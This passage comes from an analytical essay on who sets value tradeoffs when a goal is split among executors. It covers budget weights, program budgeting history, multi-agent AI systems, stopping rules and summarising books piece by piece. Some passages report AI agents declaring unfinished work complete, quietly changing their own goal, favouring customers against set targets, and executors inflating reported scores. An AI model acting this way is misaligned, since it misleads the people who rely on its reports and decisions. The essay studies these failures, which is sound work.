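The council has found the best division without comparing a book with a children's session. In Town B, the same price of 0.01 leads to requests for $20,000, $30,000 and $50,000, which is again the best division. Since the price is the same in both towns, it can't explain why their budgets differ. The budgets differ because somebody told the book buyer to use a weight of 0.6 in Town A and 0.2 in Town B. Those weights set how much a gain in books counts relative to gains in hours and sessions, so they are each town's global tradeoffs on a common scale.

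If the executors know only their local preferences, each has a score for its own results, ln(*b*), but no weight, so each asks for 1/*p*. At a price of 0.01, each wants $100,000. The council has to raise the price to 0.03, where each gets about $33,300. This is the equal split again, and it stays the same regardless of what the town cares about.

Even the equal split depends on the rating scales the executors happen to use. If the book buyer rates orders out of 100 while the other two executors rate their results out of 10, the buyer's score becomes 10 ln(*b*). The ranking of book orders stays the same, but the price that uses up the money is now 0.12, and the buyer gets about $83,300 while each of the others gets about $8,300. Whoever chose the scales has divided the budget, probably without meaning to. An executor who wanted a bigger budget could also get one by reporting larger numbers.

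Enthoven and Rowen encountered this problem in defence. They discuss setting budgets for weapon systems rather than prices for what the systems achieve, because planners can generally only rank defence results. A general can say that one air defence system is better than another, but can't tell from the numbers attached to them how much better it is, or how the improvement compares with having more bombers.

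In their model, a coordinator divides money between the managers of two weapon systems. Like the library's budget-setter, the coordinator has to know *F*, the function that combines the separate results into an overall score. In principle, the coordinator could find the best arrangement without knowing how the systems work, by running endless experiments with budgets, taxes and subsidies, but would have to evaluate *F* after each one. So a coordinator who uses prices can avoid learning how to design a bomber, but still has to know how much a better bomber force is worth compared with better air defence.

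When one subtask affects another, the coordinator can sometimes account for the effect when dividing the money, but this requires knowing more about the subtasks. For example, radar stations help bombers survive by warning them of an attack. The managers of the two systems can still work separately if the coordinator knows how much the warning helps and gives the radar stations extra money for it. In other cases, the details of one system affect the other, as when the location of the bomber bases affects how easily radar can detect an attack. Enthoven and Rowen conclude that the coordinator may then need to know practically everything about both systems.

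Prices alone have also done poorly at coordinating models of organisations. Ruefli, who built such a model, noted this himself, and Davis and Whitford describe later tests that compared his model with two others. In every test, the model that used only prices failed to settle on an answer until the researchers had changed it substantially. Models in which each unit reported how far it was from its goals came close to the best plan. Davis and Whitford built their own model on such reports. Its top level divides the organisation's overall goals among managers, and the model applies a penalty for each missed goal. Whoever uses it must first supply the overall goals and the penalties, which weight the goals against each other, for example by making the penalty for missing the books goal twice the penalty for missing the sessions goal.

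The market comparison works best when the people who make the tradeoffs also do the spending. A town with 10,000 adults could give each of them a $10 voucher to put towards books, hours or sessions. The residents would then set the weights together, instead of a planner. Someone would still have to decide whether every adult should get the same amount. Extra vouchers for parents, or for people who have never visited the library, would lead to a different budget, and reasonable people could disagree about whether to give them.

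### Program budgeting

In the 1960s, the US government tried to make this kind of division explicit through *program budgeting*, which groups spending by its purpose instead of by what the money buys. The Defense Department began using it under Robert McNamara, drawing on work by Hitch and McKean, and the other federal agencies adopted it from 1965.

Enthoven and Rowen describe the older system, which had separate budgets for personnel, maintenance, procurement, research and construction. The board that divided the money for aircraft had to choose among bombers, tankers, transports and fighters. To choose well, it would have had to know how much another bomber added to the strategic force and how much a stronger strategic force added to national security. It would have had to know the same about another fighter and air defence. A separate committee divided the money for bases. No one chose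 the country's total spending on air defence, which largely resulted from these separate decisions.

The old system still required value judgments, because the services always wanted more than the government could pay for. The department's comptroller or the Bureau of the Budget often had to reconcile the two. Enthoven and Rowen write that in a sense this was how defence policy got made, since "to make choices is to determine policy". But the budget officials lacked the military expertise to judge what a program was worth, so they often cut the programs whose defenders seemed least sure of themselves. Senior officials and members of Congress spent so much time on details, such as the fuel hydrants at a particular base, that people at lower levels settled much bigger questions by default.

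A program budget would at least put air defence and strategic bombing side by side so that someone could compare them. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky objected in 1966 that it centralised political choices. Others worried that experts were taking over. In *PPBS*, a practitioner's account of the system, Gorham (1967) mentions people who imagined that "cost-benefiters" with computers were about to make the government's decisions.

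Rowen (1970), in *Assessing the Role of Systematic Decision Making in the Public Sector*, describes the view that Wildavsky shared with the political economist Charles Lindblom. They thought public decisions should be made in small steps, through bargaining between groups, because a democratic society has no generally accepted criteria for choosing between policies. Bargaining also reflects how strongly people feel, and it lets people with different aims agree on a decision without agreeing on the reasons. For example, one councillor might support more children's sessions because she cares about early reading, and another because the sessions bring families into the town centre. They can both vote for an extra $5,000, but might disagree if they had to write down what the sessions are for and how much that is worth.

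Wildavsky added a practical objection in 1978, in an article quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Has program budgeting failed the world over?* (2020). He thought program budgeting required people to know how causes lead to consequences in every important area of policy, which is more than anyone can know. He therefore wanted organisations to make errors easy to correct. But when money goes to an objective, it's hard to abandon the objective without also abandoning the organisation that depends on it for funding. Budgets for personnel, maintenance and supplies are easier to change.

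This objection applies to bounded subtasks too, since a subtask with its own budget is a small programme. If the town funds a children's programme with its own staff, dropping the programme means cutting its staff's jobs, whereas if the town funds wages, books and repairs, the director can move a librarian from the Saturday sessions to the evening desk. The objection is probably weaker when AI agents do the subtasks, because they have no jobs to protect, but it still applies to the children who have come to rely on the sessions.

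Some of the system's defenders saw these dangers early. In *Problems, limitations, and risks of the program budget*, McKean and Anshen (1965) warned that too much centralisation could make a government less flexible and lead it to neglect alternatives and uncertainty. James Schlesinger, who later became US defense secretary, proposed a compromise, quoted in Acquisition Talk's *The issue of centralized control in defense budgeting* (2019). He wanted strong central control over expensive decisions that affected one another, such as the overall mix of forces, but not over cheap, independent research projects. In the library's case, the council would divide the $100,000 and let the executors decide how to spend $500.

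Rowen's main answer was that systematic analysis doesn't have to be centralised. He accepted that many centres of power would go on competing, and welcomed this. He wanted each to estimate costs and benefits, expected the estimates to be biased, and relied on opponents to supply better ones. He thought a few offices should look at the whole picture without expecting to produce one consistent plan. He and Enthoven had already defended rivalry between the armed services on similar grounds. They thought a fashion for nuclear weapons had left American conventional forces weak, and that those forces might have been even weaker without branches that had an interest in protecting them. Similarly, a sessions organiser who can argue for a bigger budget could protect the children's programme from a planner who underrates it.

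This answers the claim that writing down weights requires a single authority, but it's less reassuring about who gains power in practice. Rowen himself wrote that power and influence also come from the ability to command data and analyses. He reported the economist Thomas Schelling's view that introducing the system in foreign affairs would mainly strengthen the Secretary of State against other departments, rather than directly improve the budgets. Wildavsky and Rowen both assumed that budgeting means weighing some people's aims against others', but they disagreed about who should do the weighing and how much of it had to be explicit.

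### Who sets the weights in current AI systems?

AI systems that hand out work to other AI systems also have limited resources to divide. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product in which a lead agent receives a user's question, plans the work and creates subagents that search for information in parallel. The resource is computing effort, which Anthropic measures in tokens (the small units of text that a language model processes). On a test of finding obscure information online, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance. These systems typically use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, which makes them expensive.

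Early versions divided effort badly and sometimes created 50 subagents for a simple query. Anthropic's engineers therefore wrote rules into the prompts:

| Kind of question | Agents | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Simple fact-finding | 1 | 3–10 |
| Direct comparison | 2–4 subagents | 10–15 each |
| Complex research | More than 10 subagents | Divided by responsibility |

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes another line from the published prompts, an instruction for the lead agent to start by running several subagents at once, typically three.

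The user only writes the question. The engineers decided how much effort each kind of question deserves. The lead agent decides which kind the user's question is, how many subagents it needs, what each should look into and when they have found enough.

For many questions, dividing money and effort among subtasks involves few value judgments. In one of Anthropic's examples, the task is to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. Every company has to be covered, so the lead agent only has to divide the list efficiently.

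Suppose instead that the library's director asks whether to open late. The lead agent might assign three subagents to staffing costs and one to the people who can't come during the day. The answer would then probably contain a lot about costs and little about who would benefit. Two directors could agree on what each search was likely to find and still want the effort divided differently. The lead agent, not anyone at Anthropic, would have chosen the split, and the director might never learn of it.

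Anthropic's grading method also involves weighing some qualities against others. Its engineers had a language model grade each answer on the accuracy of its facts and citations, its completeness, the quality of its sources and how efficiently the system had used its tools. The model gave each answer a score and a pass or fail. Anthropic chose the criteria, but the model has to weigh a gap in an answer against a weak source. Anthropic found that this method agreed well with human judgments and worked especially well when a question had a clear answer. Human graders might not agree with one another about answers to the director's question.

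Tomašev and colleagues treat delegation more generally as a choice with several objectives, including cost, speed and reliability. Suppose an agent can have the library's catalogue updated for $3,000 with a 95% chance of success, or for $1,000 with an 85% chance. The extra $2,000 cuts the risk of failure by ten percentage points, so it is worth paying only if the town would count a failure as a loss of more than $20,000. Some of that loss might be the cost of repairs, which the agent can look up. The rest depends on how much the town values people being able to find the books they want for a year.

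Checking the work costs money too. Tomašev and colleagues say that the number of agents one person should supervise depends partly on how much cost matters compared with performance and reliability, and they would spend more on oversight of critical tasks. Contract-first decomposition can make it easier to check whether a storyteller turned up forty times, but the council would still have to decide whether its one inspector should spend time on the storyteller or the book orders.

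In their framework, the party that delegates can be a person or an AI agent. If the council hires an agent directly, it can state how much it values reliability. When that agent hands work to a second agent, and the second to a third, each has to make similar tradeoffs, and must guess how the council would weigh them unless the council's instructions come with the work. Tomašev and colleagues warn that executors tend to have a *zone of indifference*, a range of instructions they carry out without scrutiny. In a long chain of agents, small misunderstandings of what the principal wanted can then spread quickly. For example, a book buyer given the wrong budget may have no reason to question it.

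In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), one AI system set targets for another. An AI agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's office. Its instructions for the first phase, quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, were to make a profit by stocking popular products, so the people running the experiment had decided the overall aim. After Claudius lost money, partly by giving staff unwise discounts, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as CEO.

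Cash had a tool for setting objectives for Claudius, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss. These two can conflict, because a discount may be the quickest way to sell the hundredth item. In one message, Cash announced a quarterly revenue target of $15,000, banned prices with a margin below 50% and required its own approval for every financial decision. Anthropic doesn't say whether Cash chose these figures itself.

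Although profit officially counted for nearly everything, Cash approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it denied. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up the revenue entirely. The shop did start to make money, though Anthropic says this was perhaps in spite of Cash. Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic thinks they shared many of the same blind spots.

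Anthropic suspects that many of the problems arose because the models were trained to be helpful, and so made business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, the models running the shop gave weight to pleasing customers, although their instructions and targets gave that aim almost none. Newer models may keep to a written margin more strictly. But to learn how its own agent weighed books against children's sessions, a council would have to examine what the agent approved and refused, as well as the written targets.

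## Who decides that an open-ended goal has been met?

By the end of December, all three of the library's executors have finished. The book buyer has delivered 1,500 books, the building has stayed open late two evenings a week, and the organiser has run forty children's sessions. The agent now has to tell the council whether it has achieved the goal or there is more to do.

### Why a finished list doesn't settle it

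The list of subtasks may have been incomplete, as ScopeAct's plans sometimes were. The phone agent could then complete every planned subgoal and still not do what the user had asked.

A subtask can also look finished when its result is wrong. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 166 office and research tasks to compare agents that worked alone with agents that could delegate to sub-agents. With sub-agents, one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed 45 tasks that it had completed alone. In 33 of these, the main cause was bad or unchecked results spreading from one subtask to others. For example, a sub-agent assigned to collect data on teaching assistants' workloads took only a few steps and returned a summary that left out important details. Other sub-agents relied on that summary without checking it. Working alone, the same model got the task right in about half as many steps.

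Chen and colleagues list declaring a half-finished job done as a typical failure of agents on long tasks. When a task has a checkable criterion, anyone can show that the agent stopped too early. The library goal has no such criterion, and the town could always do more, such as opening the library on Sundays or delivering books to people who can't leave home. The first box of popular novels might be enough if the council only wants the library to serve the town better than it did in January, but the agent will never finish if the library has to serve the town as well as possible. The council presumably wants something in between, so somebody has to choose where to stop.

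### Three rules for stopping

The simplest rule is a fixed budget. The agent works until the year ends or the money runs out. This limits the cost, and nobody has to measure how good the library is. But whoever sets the budget has to weigh the library against other uses of the town's $100,000, such as repairing roads, much as setting the subtask budgets means weighing books against children's sessions.

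The town could also set a threshold and stop when the library is good enough. Herbert Simon studied this kind of rule. His *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) questioned the "economic man" of traditional theory, who has stable preferences and can calculate which available option ranks highest. Simon thought that real people *satisfice*, meaning they look for a satisfactory option. As Econlib's *Herbert Alexander Simon* explains, he argued that people can't maximise as economists assume because information about the alternatives is costly and they can't know the consequences of many decisions.

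An option is satisfactory if it reaches the person's *aspiration level*. Simon defined this level as the "boundary between what is considered satisfactory and unsatisfactory" (quoted in Competition Policy International's introduction to a reprint of the article). In one of his examples, a person selling a house might regard $15,000 as acceptable, anything more as very satisfactory and anything less as unsatisfactory. The seller can take the first offer of $15,000 or more without finding out what every possible buyer would pay.

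This standard doesn't distinguish between $16,000 and $25,000, since both are very satisfactory, although any sensible seller would prefer $25,000. But offers usually arrive one at a time, so a seller offered $16,000 has to decide whether to wait for a better one. A good threshold therefore depends on what waiting costs. Simon noted that economists would set the threshold at the price that makes the seller indifferent between selling and not selling, which depends on what else the seller could do with the house.

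The same reasoning leads to a third rule, which is to stop when the effort would be worth more elsewhere. If the town sets its threshold at 40,000 library visits a year, it implicitly accepts that the next thousand visits matter less than what it could do instead. Another town with the same library and forecasts might insist on 50,000.

### Working out when to stop

Suppose the town's agent can work on only one project at a time, and its next project is to improve the bus timetable. Let progress on the library run from 0 to 100, where 100 is the most the agent could ever achieve. After *t* weeks, progress is

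100(1 − e^(−*t*/10))

The agent makes the most valuable improvements first, so each week adds less than the one before. Differentiating this formula gives the rate of gain after *t* weeks, 10e^(−*t*/10). The rate starts at 10 points a week and falls to 3.7 after ten weeks and 1.4 after twenty.

Let *v* be the value to the town of a week's work on the buses, measured in points of library progress. The agent should switch to the buses when the weekly gain has fallen to *v*:

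10e^(−*t*/10) = *v*, so *t* = 10 ln(10/*v*)

The agent should stop working on the library when progress reaches 100 − 10*v*, where *v* is the value in points of a week spent on the buses. If that week is worth 5 points, the agent should stop after about 7 weeks, with 50% of the possible gain. If it is worth 1 point, the agent should stop after about 23 weeks, with 90%. If it is worth nothing, the agent should never stop, because every extra week improves the library a little.

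Two towns could agree on how fast the library will improve and how many minutes a better timetable would save each passenger, yet have *v* values of 5 and 1 because they weigh the interests of passengers and readers differently. An agent that knew everything each town wanted from its library still couldn't work out when to stop.

The three rules can lead to the same result if everything goes as expected. For a town with a *v* of 2, the best time to stop is after about 16 weeks, when progress reaches 80. A budget of 16 weeks or a threshold of 80 points would end the work at the same point. A council that chooses either is therefore acting as if a week on the buses were worth 2 points, even if it never made that comparison.

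Now suppose the work goes half as fast as everyone expected, so that progress is 100(1 − e^(−*t*/20)):

| Stopping rule | Weeks of work | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Budget of 16 weeks | 16 | 55 |
| Threshold of 80 points | 32 | 80 |
| Stop when a week adds less than 2 points | 18 | 60 |

The budget stops the work slightly too early, when another week would still add about 2.2 points. The threshold keeps the agent on the library for 14 weeks too long, and by the end a week adds only 1 point. The third rule adapts to the bad news but needs much more information. The agent can count visits and loans, but to convert them into points of progress it has to know how the town weighs books, opening hours and children's sessions. It also has to know *v*, which compares the library with the rest of the town's business. A council that can't supply these numbers may reasonably prefer a budget.

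The third rule can also make the agent stop too early when progress is uneven. In the formula, a poor week is always followed by a worse one, so the agent can safely stop as soon as the weekly gain falls below *v*. In practice, the agent might spend three weeks interviewing people who never visit the library, with no visible benefit, and then discover in the fourth that most of them can't get there by bus. If it judged each week separately, it would stop before learning this.

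### Which agent may declare the work finished?

Many current systems allow only one AI agent to decide that the whole task is finished. In MS-Eval, a main agent can call on a planning sub-agent to split a task into ordered steps. Ding and colleagues instruct the planner: "Never signal overall task completion". They give similar instructions to the sub-agents that gather information and write files. Only the main agent can use the command claim_done, which ends the task immediately. It is supposed to verify every requirement first, and it has to work without asking the user for confirmation.

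This seems sensible, because a sub-agent that has just written a spreadsheet may have no information on whether the slides exist. The tasks also leave the main agent fairly little to judge. One task, a survey of recent research on language models, requires a workbook with three named sheets, exact column headings and a fixed format for paper identifiers, as well as a presentation of at least six slides. The slides must also identify "key trends", which is vaguer, but most of the requirements are easy to check. Even so, Ding and colleagues note that many models never call claim_done, although they are instructed to.

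The lead agent in Anthropic's multi-agent research system has more discretion, because users can ask about almost anything and it decides whether more research is needed. Suppose it has found twelve good sources on late opening in small libraries. One director might want the answer now, while another might want the agent to search for another hour in case some towns tried late opening and abandoned it. The directors could agree on how likely the search is to find anything and still disagree about whether to wait.

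### Two research papers that fell short

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a much more open-ended goal. They took the central research questions of two unpublished papers and asked an agent to answer each one in a paper good enough for a top AI conference. The agents couldn't look up the answers because the original papers weren't public. The researchers who wrote those papers, and had already spent months on the same questions, then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

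One question was whether a language model's personality traits can be separated and controlled by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was how to design an alarm that warns users when a certain kind of model for tables of data has become less accurate on new data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model, and computing credits for experiments.

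The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The researchers fixed one bug in the software that ran the agents, extended the deadline by a day (included in the six days) and asked for a clearer rewrite. The authors still rejected both papers, giving the personality traits paper 2 out of 6 and the alarm paper 1 out of 6.

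Each agent could also send its paper to a separate reviewing agent that saw only the finished document. That reviewer never recommended acceptance, but one agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, although the researchers had encouraged them to use it.

The agents had money left and had not reached their own standard, so neither a budget nor a threshold explains why they stopped. They may have been right that more work wasn't worthwhile, as Kirgis and colleagues suspect that even several more weeks wouldn't have produced a positive result. But that is partly because the agents responded to criticism by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and neither started again with a new approach. A fresh start might have produced nothing for a day but a much better paper by the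 end of the week.

Kirgis and colleagues also ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the alarm question, with a program that restarted the agent whenever it stopped with time and money left. The agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out different hypotheses, which left little to test its best one properly. The resulting paper had many of the same weaknesses, so making the agent continue didn't solve the problem.

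### Mistakes and different standards

Several of the flaws that led to rejection were mistakes by any standard. The agent working on the alarm tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed this paper, called the argument a "proof by example" fallacy. The other agent trained models on text typical of a trait, such as formality, and then measured the trait by counting words typical of it. David Africa, who reviewed that paper, pointed out that this could exaggerate how well the method worked. Both papers also exceeded the page limit in the agents' instructions.

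Other criticisms depended more on what the reviewers wanted from a paper. Africa wanted the method to have a practical use that existing methods lacked. He gave the paper 3 out of 4 for originality and thought it was significant that the paper found a model could pick up the style of a badly behaved model without the bad behaviour. A company that only wanted to know whether the method was worth trying might have been satisfied with a careful negative result. Even experts who apply the same written standards often disagree. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which separate NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

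Different standards probably don't explain these two rejections, because the agents' AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections. However, the reviewers who rejected the papers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. One lenient reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight in their final reports. The sample is very small, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. They plan to repeat the experiment with newer models, which may well do better.

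A better agent would make fewer of these mistakes, but it would still have to know which standard to meet. The agent working on the alarm was supposed to design a detector. When its early attempts failed, it changed its goal and wrote a paper arguing that such detectors don't work. The experiment required a paper and didn't let the agent abstain, so this may have been the best option it could see. Some principals would welcome such a paper if it were sound, while others would rather hear on the second day that the agent was stuck, so they could spend the remaining money on something else.

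### When anyone can check the result

Some goals have a clear end. If a mathematician asks for a proof of a theorem stated in a formal language, a proof-checking program can verify every step, and anyone who runs it will get the same answer, whatever they hope to find. Software can be similar if its specification covers everything the user cares about. Kirgis and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment a similar agent built and released an iPhone app by itself, and they contrast this success with the two rejected papers.

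For goals like these, completion is a matter of fact, and any value judgments are in the specification. Suppose the library wants a program that decides who gets a popular book next. The rule could be "first come, first served" or "schoolchildren first during term". A programmer could test either one thoroughly, but two towns could still choose different rules.

A specification can also leave out something that everyone wants. For example, a navy could meet the convoy criterion by keeping its ships in harbour. Nobody objects to fixing a gap like that, but completing a specification is much harder when users disagree about what is missing.

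A mathematician who only wants to know whether the theorem is true has nothing left to decide once the checker accepts the proof. The council could try to put itself in the same position by replacing its goal with 40,000 visits a year and good ratings from 80% of visitors. The agent could then declare the work finished without knowing anything else about what the town wants. But the council would have made the value judgment when it chose those numbers, and when the agent reported success, it would also have to decide whether to stop or set higher targets for the next year.

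## Which value judgments stay inside the subtasks?

Suppose the council makes all three planning decisions itself. The book buyer now has $40,000 and a June deadline, but still has to choose 1,500 books.

Some of those choices are value judgments. The buyer could spend $600 on thirty copies of a thriller with a long waiting list, or on thirty different books for people who are learning English. Two towns could agree on how many people would borrow the books in each case and still choose differently. No decision about budgets will settle this choice, so the buyer has to find out what the town prefers or decide alone.

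This fits the hope that executors can manage with local preferences. Having to know what the rest of the project was for would be a bigger problem for the buyer. An early experiment with language models gives some idea of how often that happens.

### Summarising a novel in small pieces

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3, an early large language model, to summarise whole books. They worked at the AI company OpenAI, on a team that Christiano helped to manage. The model could take in only 2,048 tokens at once, or roughly 1,500 words, while the training books averaged more than 100,000 words.

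They therefore split the work as follows:

1. A simple program cut each book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens.
2. The model summarised each passage. It also saw as many summaries of earlier passages as would fit.
3. The program joined ten to thirteen of these summaries together, and the model summarised the result.
4. The process continued until one summary of the whole book remained, usually after three rounds of summarising summaries.

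People trained the model by writing example summaries and choosing the better of two attempts. Splitting the task made this practical, because a person needed more than 12 hours to read a whole book and another hour to summarise it. Together, these took over 50 times as long as one of the small tasks.

People judged each summary only against the text the model had received, even when that text consisted of other summaries. A good summary had to be accurate and coherent, include what was important, and leave out what wasn't. The model was therefore learning something very close to local preferences.

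Wu and colleagues tested their summarization models on the 40 most popular books of 2020. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the models' summaries from 1 to 7. The best model got a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15%. Human summaries sometimes got the same scores, but on average they were much better. Whole-book summaries also scored well below the individual subtask results, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors accumulating from one level to the next.

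Some of the errors were factual. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only that passage and reported a marriage proposal.

Other errors were misjudgments of what was important. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir never mentioned that he had been president. A detail in a mystery novel may look trivial until the last chapter. Love or resentment can build up through dozens of incidents, each too minor to include in a chapter summary, so the book's main theme can be lost from the summary of the whole book.

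In these cases separability fails, because the best summary of page 40 depends on what happens on page 300. Deciding what is important can also require a value judgment. Two readers could agree on everything that happens in a novel, but one might want to know how the plot works and the other what the marriage was like.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that splitting assumes people or models can do the parts independently, which may not be true of summarising books. They call it an open problem which tasks are suitable. Some books did seem to suit the method better than others. Only six of the 40 were non-fiction, but they included four of the five with the highest average ratings. (Wu and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence.)

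Developers still split long projects to keep each piece manageable. Many current models can read a whole novel at once, so nobody would have to split one like this today, but the conversations, invoices and complaints from a year's work on a library are far longer than a novel.

### Telling the executor what the work is for

In a smaller experiment, Wu and colleagues gave the model a purpose by adding a question about the book or film script to every step. The model had to answer the question from the text it was given or, if it couldn't, summarise whatever was relevant.

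In a sample of 100 questions, the final result correctly answered 29, while the ordinary summaries contained the answer to only 10. The model and the method of splitting were the same, so the improvement came from telling the model, at each step, what the summary was for. The name of a ship is worth keeping in a summary of a long novel only if someone wants to know which ship the hero sailed on.

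The sample was small, the researchers marked the answers themselves, and some of the questions seemed to be about the wrong book. The method also had to process the whole book again for every new question. Similarly, if a town changed its mind in July about what the library was for, its executors might have to redo work they had already done.

Still, the model needed only one extra sentence, much less than a full account of anyone's values. That is encouraging for decomposition, although "which ship did he sail on?" is a far more precise guide than "make the library serve the town better".

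Some newer systems routinely pass the original request down to each subtask. *OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for everyday requests at work, at home and in study, such as revising a set of slides with information from the web. A planner splits the request into at most six subtasks, which the agent carries out in order. For each subtask, the language model receives a local objective, the results of earlier subtasks, and the user's whole request, labelled "for reference only, do NOT answer the original task directly".

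Despite that label, the executor can't ignore the request. The same prompt requires it to name any files that belong in the final answer and to leave out any that aren't directly related to what the user originally asked for, so it has to consider the request as a whole. Zheng and colleagues give a practical reason for keeping the request in view. An agent that first does research and later edits a document may otherwise forget a formatting requirement from the beginning.

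After the last subtask, the agent combines the results and checks them against the original request. If something important is missing, it tries to repair it. Zheng and colleagues tested the splitting and the final check separately on 104 tasks, using the model GLM-5.2:

| Version | Score (0 to 1) | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No splitting, no final check | 0.771 | 27.6 minutes |
| Splitting only | 0.804 | 38.1 minutes |
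| Final check only | 0.804 | 29.7 minutes |
| Both | 0.821 | 53.6 minutes |

The final check alone improved the score as much as splitting did, and added about two minutes instead of about ten. The check also improved the version with splitting, so the executors probably left some problems even though they had seen the whole request. With 104 tasks, though, differences this small could partly be due to chance. The simplest version beat the full system on 12 tasks.

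These results don't show how much the executors gained from seeing the request, because there is no comparison with executors who saw only their own subtasks. The closest thing to one is the much older result of 29 correct answers against 10.

### Not breaking the eggs

An executor that knows its subtask is part of something larger may behave better without further instructions. John Wentworth and David Lorell, two AI alignment researchers, argue on LessWrong that a goal pursued as a means comes with implicit constraints. For example, someone who goes out for cocoa powder while baking a cake has a reason to leave the eggs, milk and oven intact, because they need those for the cake too. If they cared only about the cocoa, it wouldn't matter whether they smashed the eggs on their way to the shop.

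Getting the cocoa is an *instrumental goal*, whereas a *terminal goal* is something a person wants for its own sake. A book buyer who treats the order as an instrumental goal has a reason not to fill the room that the children's sessions need and not to quarrel with a supplier that other executors use. The council doesn't have to list these restrictions in advance.

Many of the constraints also apply to almost any project. Executors shouldn't break shared equipment, spend other people's budgets or make promises that others will have to keep. An executor could learn these without knowing anything about the town.

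Other constraints depend on the project. A kitchen assistant who hasn't seen the recipe knows not to wreck the oven, but not whether it's all right to use up the butter. Suppose the library has a corner with two old sofas, where a few pensioners spend most mornings. A buyer who needs space for 1,500 books would see it as the obvious place for new shelves, and putting them there wouldn't interfere with any of the three subtasks. To see a reason to leave the corner alone, the buyer would have to know that the town cares about the pensioners' company as well as about books, opening hours and children.

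### Prices and options in a new situation

Christiano's narrow learner, which picks up people's current subgoals instead of their deepest values, has a related problem when circumstances change. Suppose it has learned from a year of the town's decisions that an hour in the meeting room is worth $20 and an hour of a librarian's time is worth $35. In an ordinary week, these two figures are enough to decide whether the book buyer should use the room to unpack deliveries.

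Then, in January, the heating fails in a nearby block of flats for elderly people, and the library is the only warm public building within walking distance. An hour in the meeting room is now worth far more than $20. A learner with only the list of prices can't work this out, because the list doesn't include what the room is for. If it also had a rough idea that the town wants its elderly residents to be warm and safe, it could at least tell that the hour is worth more than before.

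By default, a narrow learner wouldn't detect that its weighting of the town's priorities was out of date. Someone would have to give it new information, or its developers would have to make it good at recognising when to ask. A defender of the narrow approach could reply that priorities usually change gradually, so a slightly outdated system will do little harm. Until it gets an answer, it can keep the town's options open.

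Most choices keep some options open and close others, so keeping options open may be a less safe rule than it sounds for an agent that doesn't know what people want. Suppose the buyer has $5,000 left in October, and a supplier offers books with a list price of $6,250 for that amount if the buyer orders now. Waiting loses the discount but keeps the money available for an emergency that has a one-in-ten chance of happening by December. If there is no emergency, the buyer will spend the money on books at full price.

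Let *X* be the value to the town of having the $5,000 in an emergency, measured in dollars' worth of books at list price. Ordering now is worth 6,250. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 5,000 + 0.1*X* on average, so it's better only if

4,500 + 0.1*X* > 6,250, or *X* > 17,500

The buyer should therefore keep the option open only if $5,000 in an emergency is worth more to the town than $17,500 of new books. This comparison is a global tradeoff. Two towns could agree on the discount and the chance of an emergency but have different values of *X*, because one cares more about keeping pensioners warm and the other about buying books.

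People usually know what their options are for, so it's easy to overlook that they use this knowledge to judge them. Someone who knows how to multiply can work out any entry in a multiplication table, but to someone who doesn't, the table is a long list of unrelated facts. Similarly, a system that doesn't know people's goals might have to learn the value of each option separately, and would have trouble with new ones.

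A more defensible version of the narrow approach accepts that the system needs some knowledge of people's final goals, such as that they generally don't want to die and prefer happiness to suffering. The system would use this knowledge to interpret people's more immediate wishes, but wouldn't turn it into a score to maximize. Similarly, a good human assistant uses what they know about their boss's priorities to guess whether a meeting can move, but doesn't try to reorganize the boss's life around those priorities.

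This description of what executors need seems right to me, but it weakens the original argument, which concluded that no AI system needs a model of its principal's values as a whole. The revised conclusion is that an executor needs only a rough model, one that nobody would trust as a target to maximise. That is still an advantage, because an executor with a slightly wrong model may misprice the meeting room for a week, whereas a system that maximised the same model would repeat the error in everything it did.

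Such a model has the same limit as Drexler's models of human approval, though. The executor can learn from the model that the pensioners' comfort matters, but not how many books this particular town would give up for it.

### When the executor mistakes a means for an end

An executor that learns what the town wants from its choices may not be able to tell means from ends. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream while her AI assistant watches. She may like vegetables better, or she may prefer ice cream and be thinking of her health. The assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for a healthier kind of ice cream in the second.

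One might expect this mistake to be fairly harmless, since an assistant that values the means will at least do the kinds of things that people do on the way to their goals. Marklund and colleagues show that it can be disastrous, using an example with three states:

- In the *common state*, the agent gains nothing. If it tries to move on, it has a small chance *ε* of succeeding at each step.
- The *instrumental goal* costs the agent 1 point for each step it spends there. It can stay, or move on to the terminal goal.
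- The *terminal goal* is worth *M* points, where *M* is large. The agent then returns to the common state.

Let *M* be 100 and *ε* be 1/50. An agent that always moves on spends an average of 50 steps in the common state, one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. It gains 100 − 1 = 99 points every 52 steps.

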